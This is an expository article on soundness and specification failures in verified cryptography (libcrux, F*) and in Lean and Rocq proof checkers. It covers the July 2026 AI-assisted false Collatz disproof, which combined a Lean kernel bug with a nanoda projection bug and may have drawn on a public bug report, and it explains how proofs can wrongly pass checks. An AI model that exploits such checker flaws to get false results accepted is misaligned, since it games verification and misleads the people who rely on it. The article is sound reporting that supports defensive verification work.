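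*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related encryption library. Nine are in code that nobody had verified. One was an endianness bug that caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol. In another, a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs returns to zero when it overflows, so the library reuses a number that must never repeat under the same key. This can expose messages or let an attacker forge them.

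Two of the nine affect the ML-DSA code that decides whether a signature is valid. *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, explains both. ("CE Labs" is the firm's name for Cryspen.) A signature contains a list of numbers, and the standard requires each to be smaller in absolute value than γ₁ − β, for fixed constants γ₁ and β. The Rust code compared them with 2γ₁ − β instead. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the correct limit is 130,994 and the code used 262,066. The signature format cannot represent a number larger than 131,072, so the check could never fail. In the other bug, a loop checked the previous row's count instead of the current one, so it never checked the last row's count. A malicious signer could use either bug to make a signature that libcrux accepted and a correct implementation rejected. The proofs did not cover either piece of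 code.

The remaining four errors are in specifications and proofs.

### The wrong decompression constant

ML-KEM shortens its messages by compressing numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits, and later expands them. Expanding a compressed value y means computing 3,329 × y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest integer. Programs often do this with integer division, which rounds down, so they first add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), to 3,329 × y.

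The F* specification added 1,664 for every d. That is the right amount for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the author had used it for both functions. The effect depends on d:

| d | y | F* specification | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which reported the error, lists five values of d and states that the specification is wrong for every input at each of them. That is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the specification is wrong for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

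The Rust code used the correct formula, so messages expanded correctly. F* could not have proved that the code matched the specification, because for d = 1 and y = 0 the code returns 0 and the specification requires 832. But the build settings listed the module containing the claimed proof as one to admit, so F* accepted the module's claims without checking them. Cryspen's table of verification results nevertheless marked the module as verified for correctness. The mistake had been in the file since its first version, in August 2024.

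Two more errors went unnoticed because F* had not checked the relevant proofs. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by converting them into another form with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform. It must convert the product back before adding ordinary polynomials to it. The encryption specification left out this step in one of two nearly identical formulas. The Rust code did convert the product back, but its postcondition also left out the step, and the developers had marked the function so that F* did not try to verify it.

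The other error was in a lemma about reading 12-bit numbers from a list of bytes. These numbers range from 0 to 4,095, but according to the lemma, each fits in one bit. A programmer had added the lemma in a change intended to remove `admit` from the proofs, apparently copying it from the 1-bit version. The build admitted this module by default because it was slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no script or automatic test in the repository that turned the check on.

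Running the proofs in F* would probably have exposed all three. None of them is evidence of a soundness bug in F* or Z3, because neither tool was given the claims to check.

### The false axiom about multiplication

A full run would not have caught the fourth error. It concerns AVX2, a set of processor instructions that work on many numbers at once. F* cannot verify the processor itself, so the libcrux developers described the instructions in a specification file. One function in that file should multiply two 16-bit numbers, x and y, to give a 32-bit result, but its definition multiplied x by x.

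Symbolic Software traces how the mistake stayed hidden:

1. An attribute on the function tells F* not to show its definition to Z3. Programmers do this to keep queries manageable.
2. Z3 therefore knows the function only through lemmas in the same file. One states that multiplying by zero gives zero, another that multiplying by a power of two shifts the bits to the left.
3. The lemmas are `val` declarations without proofs, and no implementation file supplies any. F* accepts them as axioms.
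4. The axioms describe real multiplication, so they contradict the definition. For x = 3 and y = 0, the definition gives 9 and the axiom gives 0.

Z3 is never given both, so it never derives the contradiction. The file then uses the function to specify whole instructions. One AVX2 instruction takes two pairs of numbers, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, but the faulty definition makes its specification a₁² + a₂².

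Symbolic Software concludes that F* would accept incorrect code because of these axioms. It could, but the risk is narrower than that suggests. While the definition stays hidden, Z3 uses lemmas that are true of ordinary multiplication, and the post gives no example of faulty code that passed. A proof could derive 9 = 0, and from that any other statement, if a programmer revealed the definition to Z3 or if F* used its own evaluator, which the attribute does not restrict.

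The compiled library was unaffected because it uses the processor's real multiplication instructions, and F* specifications never become part of the program.

### How Cryspen described the verification

Kobeissi mainly criticizes what Cryspen had told its users. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes the company's statements that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". Cryspen's description of its ML-KEM package, *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), was more specific, listing the arithmetic, the NTT, serialization and the general code for the high-level algorithms as formally verified. However, serialization and the high-level code both include modules that the build admitted.

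Bhargavan published his account on 12 February 2026, a week after the first findings. He writes that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, which are not all of libcrux, and that users must also trust hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. A compiler can also make running time depend on a secret in code designed to prevent this, and Cryspen offers no formal guarantee against it. He describes libcrux as a young library that has not had a full release. He takes responsibility for one of the bugs, which was in code for older processors that his test machines never ran. He adds that no bugs had been found in the verified code by then.

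Symbolic Software replied within days, citing the three ML-KEM errors. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bug. None of the four specification and proof errors made the Rust code compute a wrong result, so Bhargavan's statement can be true if "code" means the program that runs. But when he described HACL*, he counted two specification errors among the project's bugs, and by that standard the errors in libcrux's specifications are bugs too.

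Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before the developers merge it, but Symbolic Software's search of the repository suggests that this automatic run skipped the slow modules. If so, a change could pass while a lemma about 12-bit numbers remained false, and a user who read "verified" in the table had no reason to suspect it. Bhargavan said that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation that week to make the limits clearer.

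Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cryspen develops the libraries and Symbolic Software offers cryptographic audits. Symbolic Software also complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then merged the same changes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. An advisory from Cryspen (2026), also dated 12 February, credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs it lists. The technical findings do not depend on who is right about this, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic in the table above.

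In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi also compares libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differ in how well they document what they have proved and in whether their automatic tests run the proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) reports that hax's translation from Rust to F* can misrepresent parts of a program or leave them outside the proof.

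On 4 March 2026, Cryspen merged fixes for the two errors in the ML-DSA signature check and credited their discoverer. In May, RustSec (2026), a database of security problems in Rust packages, reported that the AVX2 version of the same algorithm had another bug and could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also created the key used to verify it. Cryspen fixed that bug in version 0.0.9.

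## Lean: the elaborator, the kernel and the independent checkers

Unlike F*, Lean requires a proof term. The elaborator turns what the user writes into fully explicit terms, and the kernel checks them. The kernel can catch a faulty proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem statement, which the elaborator also produces, matches what the user meant.

### The absolute value as a proof term

In Lean, the absolute-value function and the second half of its specification could read:

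```
def absVal (x : Int) : Int :=
  if x < 0 then -x else x

theorem absVal_eq (x : Int) : absVal x = x ∨ absVal x = -x :=
  if h : x < 0 then Or.inr (if_pos h) else Or.inl (if_neg h)
```

To prove "A or B", one proves either side and labels the proof `Or.inl` (left) or `Or.inr` (right). In the first case, `h` is a proof that x < 0. Applying the library lemma `if_pos` to `h` proves that the `if` expression equals its first branch.

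The elaborator fills in what the text leaves out. It expands `x < 0` into an expression with four arguments: the type `Int`, the meaning of "less than" for integers, `x`, and the integer 0. It finds the meaning of "less than" by searching for an instance, a declaration that gives a general symbol such as `<` or `+` its meaning for a particular type.

The kernel then works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. In the first case, `if_pos h` proves

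(if x < 0 then −x else x) = −x

but the theorem asks for absVal x = −x. The kernel replaces `absVal` with its definition, and the two match. If the programmer had left out the minus sign in the definition, `if_pos h` would prove that the expression equals x, and the kernel would reject the term because it has x where the theorem needs −x.

### What the kernel checks

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, describes it as the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. Its main checks are:

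- **Types.** A function that expects an integer must receive one, and a lemma that expects a proof of x < 0 must receive such a proof.
- **Definitional equality.** The kernel treats two expressions as the same if computation turns one into the other, as it does with absVal (−5) and 5. It also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.
- **Inductive definitions.** Users define a datatype by listing its constructors, and the kernel has to refuse definitions that would lead to a contradiction.
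- **Universe levels.** `Int` belongs to the universe `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. If the kernel confused two levels, a type could contain itself.

Without restrictions, an inductive definition could make it possible to prove `False`. Suppose a type `Bad` had one constructor, which took a function from `Bad` to `False`. Any element `b` of `Bad` would then contain such a function, and applying it to `b` would prove `False`. This argument is itself a function from `Bad` to `False`, so the constructor could turn it into an element of `Bad`. Applying the function to that element would prove `False` without any assumption. The kernel rejects the definition because the constructor of `Bad` takes a function whose input type is `Bad`.

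Definitional equality is the hardest part to check quickly. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026), which presents a second checker for Lean, explains that the worst cases would take an astronomical amount of time, so the kernel uses heuristics to decide what to unfold first. If the heuristics miss an equality, the kernel rejects a valid proof, but the user can usually get around this by adding intermediate steps.

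### Axioms and the command that lists them

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, uses three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` applies when a user builds a new type by identifying related elements of an old one. It makes those elements equal in the new type.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has at least one, without saying which.

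The command `#print axioms absVal_eq` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the list includes `sorryAx`, some proof is incomplete, usually because somebody wrote the placeholder `sorry`. The editor's blue check marks do not reveal a gap in an earlier lemma. According to The Lean Language Reference, they show only that the kernel accepted the current proof, given the declarations before it.

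Any other name in the list is an additional axiom, and the theorem may be false if that axiom is false. This command follows the dependencies of one theorem, whereas `dafny audit` searches a program for assumptions.

### A valid proof of a different theorem

The list of axioms cannot show whether the theorem means what it appears to mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a discussion on the Lean forum, gives a two-line example:

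```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the elaborator interpret `+` on natural numbers as multiplication. The kernel therefore receives the true statement 1 × 0 = 0 and correctly accepts its proof. The project builds, `#print axioms` lists no suspicious axioms, and Lean still displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. A reader would probably notice the first line here, but could easily miss it among thousands of lines of machine-written code.

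A theorem can also fail to reach the kernel. In the DeepSeek case of 2025, a bug in Lean's front end kept a theorem whose proof appeared to succeed out of Lean's record of accepted declarations. Rute points out that rechecking the stored proofs would not have been enough, because the checker was not given the theorem that should have been among them. The proof used ordinary tactics, so searching for suspicious code would not have reliably exposed the problem either.

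### Big numbers and compiled code

Lean defines natural numbers with two constructors, zero and successor. Written out this way, 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero, and a 20-digit number would not fit in any computer's memory. The kernel therefore stores numbers compactly and uses built-in code for 15 operations, including addition, multiplication and division.

This code is part of the trusted computing base. If built-in multiplication gave a wrong product for one pair of large numbers, the kernel could accept a proof of that product by computation. A user could also prove the correct product from the definition of multiplication, and the two results would contradict each other.

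The official kernel also recognizes these operations by name and does not check their definitions. Someone who replaced Lean's basic library could define `Nat.add` as something other than addition and derive a contradiction. Carneiro calls this technically unsound, although Lean does not support replacing that library. His checker, also called Lean4Lean, first verifies that a + 0 = a and that a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1.

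The tactic `native_decide` adds much more trusted code. Suppose a claim covers ten million numbers and a program can test each one. The kernel may be too slow to run the program, so `native_decide` has Lean compile and run it. If the program returns "true", Lean adds the result as an axiom.

The theorem then depends on the compiler, the runtime, and library annotations that tell the compiler to replace a function's definition with faster code, often written in C or C++. Lean does not prove that the replacement behaves like the original. Niels Voss, in Rute's discussion, estimates that Lean has hundreds of these replacements and thinks it very unlikely that all are correct.

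Carneiro describes native evaluation as "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it. The Lean Language Reference expresses less concern about established tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about machine numbers. These tactics also use native evaluation, but rely on a fixed body of code that Lean's developers have vetted. A user who calls `native_decide` directly may rely on any replacement in any imported library.

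The Reference still states that `#print axioms` reports native evaluation as `Lean.trustCompiler`. But the Lean 4.33.1 output that Trail of Bits published lists a separate axiom named after the theorem, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A script that searches only for the old name would miss the new axiom. Rejecting every axiom except the three standard ones is safer.

### The string behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

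That axiom comes from Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof exploited `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that returns part of a string. For an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

One Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem evaluates the same expression twice. Ordinary evaluation proves that the result is empty, but `native_decide` adds an axiom stating that it is not. The theorem then follows from the contradiction.

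The kernel evaluated the logical definition correctly and then made a valid inference from a false axiom. Running `#print axioms` would have shown that the proof depended on compiled code, which the blue check marks did not indicate.

Lean's developers proposed a fix for a related memory-safety problem about 90 minutes after the report and merged it within about three hours. They removed the remaining difference between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report.

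### A buffer overflow under a verified program

An error in the runtime can also make a verified program unsafe without making its theorem false. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described how a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, states that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original.

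In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an experiment in which an AI agent, Claude, fuzzed lean-zip. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it believed to be correct. Sixteen fuzzers ran 105.8 million tests over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified Lean code but exposed two bugs elsewhere.

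The more serious bug was in the runtime function that allocates memory for byte arrays. An array with room for n bytes needs n + 24 bytes. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes, while the calling code could write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow if it listed a false, enormous size for an item.

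The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser used the size stated in a ZIP file without checking it, and crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

Neither bug contradicts the compression theorem, which concerns mathematical functions on byte arrays and doesn't cover memory allocation or ZIP headers. Running lean-zip safely requires a correct runtime, but a program that doesn't use Lean's runtime can recheck a proof. The blog post therefore overstates the dependence when it claims that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime.

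### Rechecking proofs outside Lean

A second reason to use a separate program is that Lean tactics can run arbitrary code. Opening or building a hostile file can therefore compromise the computer, and a tactic can use low-level functions to add a theorem without sending it to the kernel.

`lean4checker` guards against the simpler tricks. It reruns the kernel on the declarations and proofs that Lean saved during the build. It does not check that the saved files are well formed, and it accepts `1 + 0 = 0` because the proof is valid for the altered statement.

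Lean's *Comparator* describes a stricter tool, which starts from a trusted "challenge" file containing the intended statement. The person submitting a proof supplies a separate "solution" file. The comparator then:

1. builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the computer;
2. exports the resulting statements and proofs as data;
3. checks that the theorem and all the definitions its statement uses are the same in both;
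4. checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms;
5. sends the solution through the official kernel and, if the user chooses, through a second checker called nanoda.

In the forum example, `+` means addition in the challenge and multiplication in the solution, so the third step fails. The fourth step would reject the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem if the user permits only the standard axioms. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard uses the comparator to check submitted solutions automatically.

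The user still has to trust the sandbox, the comparator and the challenge file, and must not have built the solution outside the sandbox beforehand. Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and somebody has to inspect that definition separately. For example, a challenge might ask for a proposition P and a proof that P is equivalent to a conjecture. The challenge's author expects P to be "true" or "false", but a solver could define P as the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one step.

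Speed also limits rechecking. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argued in Rute's discussion that rechecking everything suits high-profile results but takes too long for AI training.

### Nanoda and the Kernel Arena

Nanoda is an independent checker written in Rust. If a proof passes both nanoda and the official kernel, a bug in only one of them is not enough for a false result to be accepted. Two kernels can still wrongly accept the same proof, as happened with a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026.

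The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five checkers there. By late November there were 36 entries, including programs in COBOL, TeX and assembly language. The tests then included 150 valid and 97 invalid proofs. Eleven entries, among them two versions of the official kernel, classified all of these correctly. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof.

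The table shows four complete checkers and one experimental one, vow-lean-kernel. "No answer" includes crashes and timeouts. The Arena calculates the times from processor instruction counts, so they differ from the time a user would wait.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | No answer | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
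| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 1 | 44 | did not finish |

The Lean Kernel Arena's page on vow-lean-kernel describes it as sound by construction on what it accepts, but the two invalid proofs it accepted contradict this. Even a perfect score does not prove soundness, because the tests can only cover errors somebody has thought of.

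The entries are also less independent than their number suggests. Some are different builds of the same program, and others began as copies. Sonanoda, an earlier entry, is a version of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. Copies can inherit the original's errors, so running ten related checkers may catch few errors that running one would miss.

### What Lean4Lean has proved about the kernel

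Lean4Lean is a less independent check than nanoda because Carneiro based it closely on the official C++ kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's page on Lean4Lean warns that it probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs. But Carneiro wrote it in Lean, so he can prove theorems about it, and because the two kernels are similar, what he learns often applies to the official one.

He has verified the main body of the type checker, including its four central functions. Two simplify expressions, one works out an expression's type, and one tests definitional equality. He proved that if the equality test receives two well-typed expressions and returns "true", they are definitionally equal under Lean's rules.

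Important parts are still missing:

- The proofs do not cover inductive types or the built-in operations that extract a field from a structure.
- They do not cover the function that adds a new declaration. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, since nobody can use the kernel without that function.
- They rely on unproved conjectures about Lean's rules, including one that all the types of an expression are definitionally equal. Carneiro thought he had proved this in 2019, but later found an error in a lemma.

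The rules themselves must also be sound. Carneiro's 2019 work also showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when any finite number of axioms about very large infinite sets are added. The error does not affect that result, but Lean 4 has since changed the rules for inductive types and structures, so the old proof no longer applies directly. According to *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026), nobody had yet formalized a soundness proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that Lean, if consistent, cannot prove its own soundness without further assumptions.

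The unfinished verification has already exposed a soundness bug. Lean stores a 64-bit summary with each expression, which helps the kernel check quickly whether the expression contains variables. Carneiro could not prove that the summary was always right, because a large enough expression could overflow it. Lean detected the overflow and printed an error, but then continued with a summary of 0, which meant "no variables".

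The same problem affected universe levels. The level max(0, u) equals u, so wrapping u in this operation 2²⁴ times still gives u. But the nested expression overflowed the summary, so Lean treated it as not containing u. This made it possible to prove that any two levels were equal, including 0 and 1.

Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the overflow occurs. Lean4Lean's proofs still depend on an assumption that conflicts with the summary's definition in Lean. The assumption and the definition differ only in cases that can no longer arise when the program runs, but Lean's logic does not reflect this.

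### How large is the official kernel?

Published estimates of the official kernel's size differ by a factor of about ten. Henrik Böving described it as "a couple of thousand lines of C++ code", a description discussed in a forum exchange (Philogy and Srinivas, 2024). Van Doorn (2025) guessed about 20,000 lines and noted that there is no sharp boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean. He put nanoda and Lean4Lean at 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, including code for displaying expressions, which a minimal checker would not need.

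Neither figure for the official kernel comes with a list of the files it includes. This matters because the kernel, though written in C++, also relies on a definition of expressions that is written in Lean and shared with the elaborator. The faulty calculation behind the overflow bug was in that definition, so a count of the kernel's C++ files would have left it out.

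## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A disproof has to show that some number never reaches 1.

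Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and it passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. But it exploited a bug in the official kernel that could have been used just as easily to prove the conjecture.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later, according to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

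Two of the usual precautions, `#print axioms` and the comparator, would not have helped. According to the public vulnerability record in Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the proof of `False` uses no axioms, so `#print axioms` would have shown nothing unusual. Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 (2026) add that the bug works even against the comparator.

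### The argument that the kernel never examined

An inductive type is one that a user defines by listing every way to build its values. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number placed in front of another list. Lean's `List` takes the element type as a parameter, so it can hold elements of any type.

A nested inductive type refers to itself inside some other type. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gives the example of a tree whose node holds a list of smaller trees:

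```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

To check this definition, the kernel makes a temporary copy of `List`, here called `ListTree`, that holds only trees. A `ListTree` is either empty or a tree placed in front of another `ListTree`, and the node of a `Tree` now holds a `ListTree`. Neither type now refers to itself inside another type, so the kernel can check them by its ordinary rules. It then replaces the copy with `List Tree`.

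The copy could lose part of the original if a type had a parameter that none of its constructors mentioned. Suppose `Tagged α n` holds one value of type α and is labelled with a number n. If a new type T has a constructor that takes a `Tagged T 5`, the temporary copy of `Tagged` holds a T, but the 5 appears nowhere in it. The kernel checked the copy, so it never checked the 5, and it would have accepted the definition even with an ill-typed expression in place of the 5. Later steps relied on the whole definition, including the unchecked part, and a carefully chosen expression led to a proof of `False`. The fix makes the kernel check the types of these arguments too.

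An honest user was very unlikely to run into the bug, because Lean's front end checks the same arguments and rejects an ill-typed one. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. According to the vulnerability record, which rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10, the attacker's code has to run inside Lean, for instance when somebody builds a project. This requirement is easy to meet where people submit proofs for automatic checking, because the checking service builds whatever they send.

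Existing mathematics appears unaffected. In late November, Lean 4.35.0 accepted the version of Mathlib that Lean Kernel Arena uses as a test, so nothing in that version depended on the check being missing.

Breitner at first thought that the front end translated nested types before passing them to the kernel. With that design, the kernel would have received only the two ordinary types, and a translation error could not have proved `False`. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the incident on the Machine Logic blog, raises the design question in its title but also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

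### Why nanoda accepted the same proof

Nanoda did check the argument, but it had a bug in how it handled projections, expressions that extract one field from a structure. A projection names the type of structure it applies to, and nanoda did not verify that name. It could therefore accept a projection for the first field of a `Date` that was applied to a `Person`.

Jeremy Chen had reported this error, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof on the day he published it.

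The proof had a faulty projection in the position that the official kernel skipped. According to Lean's release notes, the kernel bug made it possible to combine it with a flaw in the second checker. Because the kernel ignored whatever was in that position, an attacker could put any ill-typed expression there that the second checker accepted.

Nanoda was written separately from the official kernel, and its error was unrelated to the kernel's. Using both checkers protects well against accidents, because an honest proof would almost never trigger both errors at once. It protects less against someone who looks for an error in each checker and combines them.

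It is unclear whether the AI did this deliberately. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that the errors surfaced close together because models strong enough to find them had become available. If the model did use the nanoda report, which was public, the report supplied half of an attack on anyone who had not yet updated that checker.

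The fix to the official kernel suggests that its type checker could already reject the faulty projection once it examined it. The fix only made the kernel type-check the argument it had skipped, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* says that this change closed the hole. This conflicts with the vulnerability record, which states that the official kernel also failed to verify the structure named in a projection and so implies that the checkers shared an error.

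Lean4Lean shared the official kernel's error because Carneiro had ported its code for inductive types from that kernel. In February, in the forum thread where van Doorn discussed the kernel's size, Breitner had described only the official kernel, Lean4Lean and nanoda as serious and complete checkers. Before nanoda's fix in July, all three contained errors that this one proof could exploit, so running Lean4Lean in addition to the other two would have made no difference.

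### Eight soundness bugs in a month

Kumar's proof exposed the second kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed that month. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes of July 22 announced the fix in version 4.32.1. When the kernel checks a function's body, it replaces the function's argument with a free variable, a temporary placeholder that means nothing elsewhere. The kernel checked that no such placeholder remained in a finished definition or theorem, but it didn't check opaque declarations, whose values it never unfolds.

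A malicious program can exploit Hulin's bug only if it runs in the same process as the kernel, where it could cheat in cruder ways anyway. The comparator avoids the problem by exporting the proof to a file and checking it in a new process. Kumar's proof still passes because its flaw is in the proof itself, so the official kernel makes the same mistake when it reads the file.

Lean's release notes for 4.33.0 (2026) mark which of the errors they list can survive export. With the fixes in 4.33.1, eleven days later, the total comes to eight soundness bugs:

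| Error | First release with the fix | Survives export? |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations | 4.32.1, July 22 | No |
| Unchecked arguments for unused parameters | 4.32.2, July 28 | Yes |
| An error in the module system | 4.33.0, August 10 | No |
| Failure to recognize some universe levels that could amount to `Prop`, the universe of propositions | 4.33.0, August 10 | Yes |
| Clashes with the kernel's internal names for nested types | 4.33.0, August 10 | No |
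| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1, August 21 | Yes |
| Data extracted from proofs | 4.33.1, August 21 | Yes |
| Overflow of a reference count in the runtime | 4.33.1, August 21 | Not reported |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three using the company's internal models, according to Lean's release notes for 4.34.0 (2026).

The equality error involved a cache. The kernel's equality test can miss true equalities, so it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but not that a equals c. Once the kernel had confirmed the first two equalities, the cache supplied the third, so a test's result depended on which tests the kernel had run before. The third equality was mathematically correct, but a crafted definition used the changing results to make the kernel generate a recursor, the basic rule for defining functions on an inductive type, whose type and computation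 rule did not match. That was enough to prove `False`. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this error, and nanoda rejected both.

The next error was in how Lean's kernel checks projections, which extract data from a value. Lean must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, one proof could contain the value "true" and another the value "false", and since Lean treats proofs of the same proposition as equal, true would equal false. The kernel therefore checks whether a value is a proof before it allows a projection. When it could not simplify the value's type far enough to tell, it wrongly treated the value as a non-proof and allowed the projection. Lean's release notes for 4.33.1 (2026) report that nanoda also accepted the bogus proof that exploited this error, but Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the bug.

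The developers also had to repair a second copy of that faulty check elsewhere in the kernel. A comment beside the copy stated that the code should use the main version.

The runtime error was in the 32-bit counter that tracks the remaining references to an object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, so that the kernel kept using memory the runtime had already released. The attacker could then use this to prove `False`. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

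Version 4.33.1 also requires a newer release of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean give unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

The same release also made the kernel reject definitions in which a nested type refers to itself with a different parameter, although the example described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* is not known to prove `False`. Arthur Adjedj had pointed out in July, while the developers were discussing the fix for Kumar's proof, that the fix did not cover this similar kind of definition.

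### De Moura's statements of March 2026

Lean's designers wanted a simple kernel partly because people periodically reported soundness bugs in Rocq. Carneiro recounts that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. In March 2026, de Moura claimed less for Lean 4, saying that the known bugs lay outside the core type-checking logic and that each had been caught by at least one independent kernel.

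The July bug was in the code that prepares nested definitions, which failed to send an argument to the type checker, so it does not clearly contradict the first claim. The August bugs are harder to reconcile with that claim because they were in how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal and whether a value is a proof, which are central parts of type checking. Both errors were older than the reports. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, an exported proof that exploits them passes the official kernel as far back as version 4.28.0. De Moura's claim was about known bugs, and these were not yet known in March.

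Kumar's proof left the second claim technically intact, since the latest version of nanoda rejected it. The August error in handling proofs is a more serious challenge to the claim, because a single mistake got past both the official kernel and nanoda. Of the three checkers that Breitner had called complete, only Lean4Lean was unaffected. In this case, Lean4Lean, a port, may have been a better safeguard than nanoda, which was written separately.

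### What the developers concluded

De Moura's postmortem attributes the July error to a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. It concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. The advice about updates is sound, but the argument from two bugs does not apply to the error that the official kernel and nanoda shared in August.

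After the July bug, the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, promised to invest in more testing, stronger checks and more independent checkers. Some of this work soon appeared in the kernel. Since version 4.33.1, the kernel has checked the recursors it generates instead of assuming they are correct, and by default it refuses to compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes. Breitner also wrote a new checker, lean-inductive-models, which rejects both exploits of the equality cache.

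The Lean Kernel Arena turned several of the false proofs into permanent tests. In late November, the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean all rejected the test based on Kumar's proof. Another entry, metalean-fast, still accepted it.

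## Rocq and the seven proofs of False

Lean's front end rewrites recursive functions in terms of recursors before passing them to the kernel. Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly, so it has to check that they terminate. It also handles modules and contains two fast evaluators. These extra parts account for many of the soundness bugs found in Rocq.

### A two-line proof of False

Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, show what goes wrong without a termination check:

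```
#[bypass_check(guard)]
Fixpoint boom (n : nat) : False := boom n.
```

The second line declares that `boom` turns any natural number into a proof of `False`. By that declaration, the body `boom n` is a proof of `False`, so the definition has no type error and `boom 0` proves `False`. Evaluating `boom 0` would never finish, but the kernel can accept a proof without evaluating it.

The first line switches off the guard checker, the part of the kernel that normally rejects such definitions. The checker requires every recursive call to use a smaller piece of the original argument. A function applied to m + 1 may call itself on m, but `boom` calls itself on the same n.

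It is often hard to tell what counts as a smaller piece. Tan and Forster give the example of division by repeated subtraction, where dividing k + 1 by n makes a recursive call on k − n. Rocq must check that k − n is no larger than k. When k is 0, the subtraction function can return either the constant 0 or k itself. The value is the same, but Rocq accepts the division function only if subtraction returns k, because it doesn't count the constant 0 as a piece of k.

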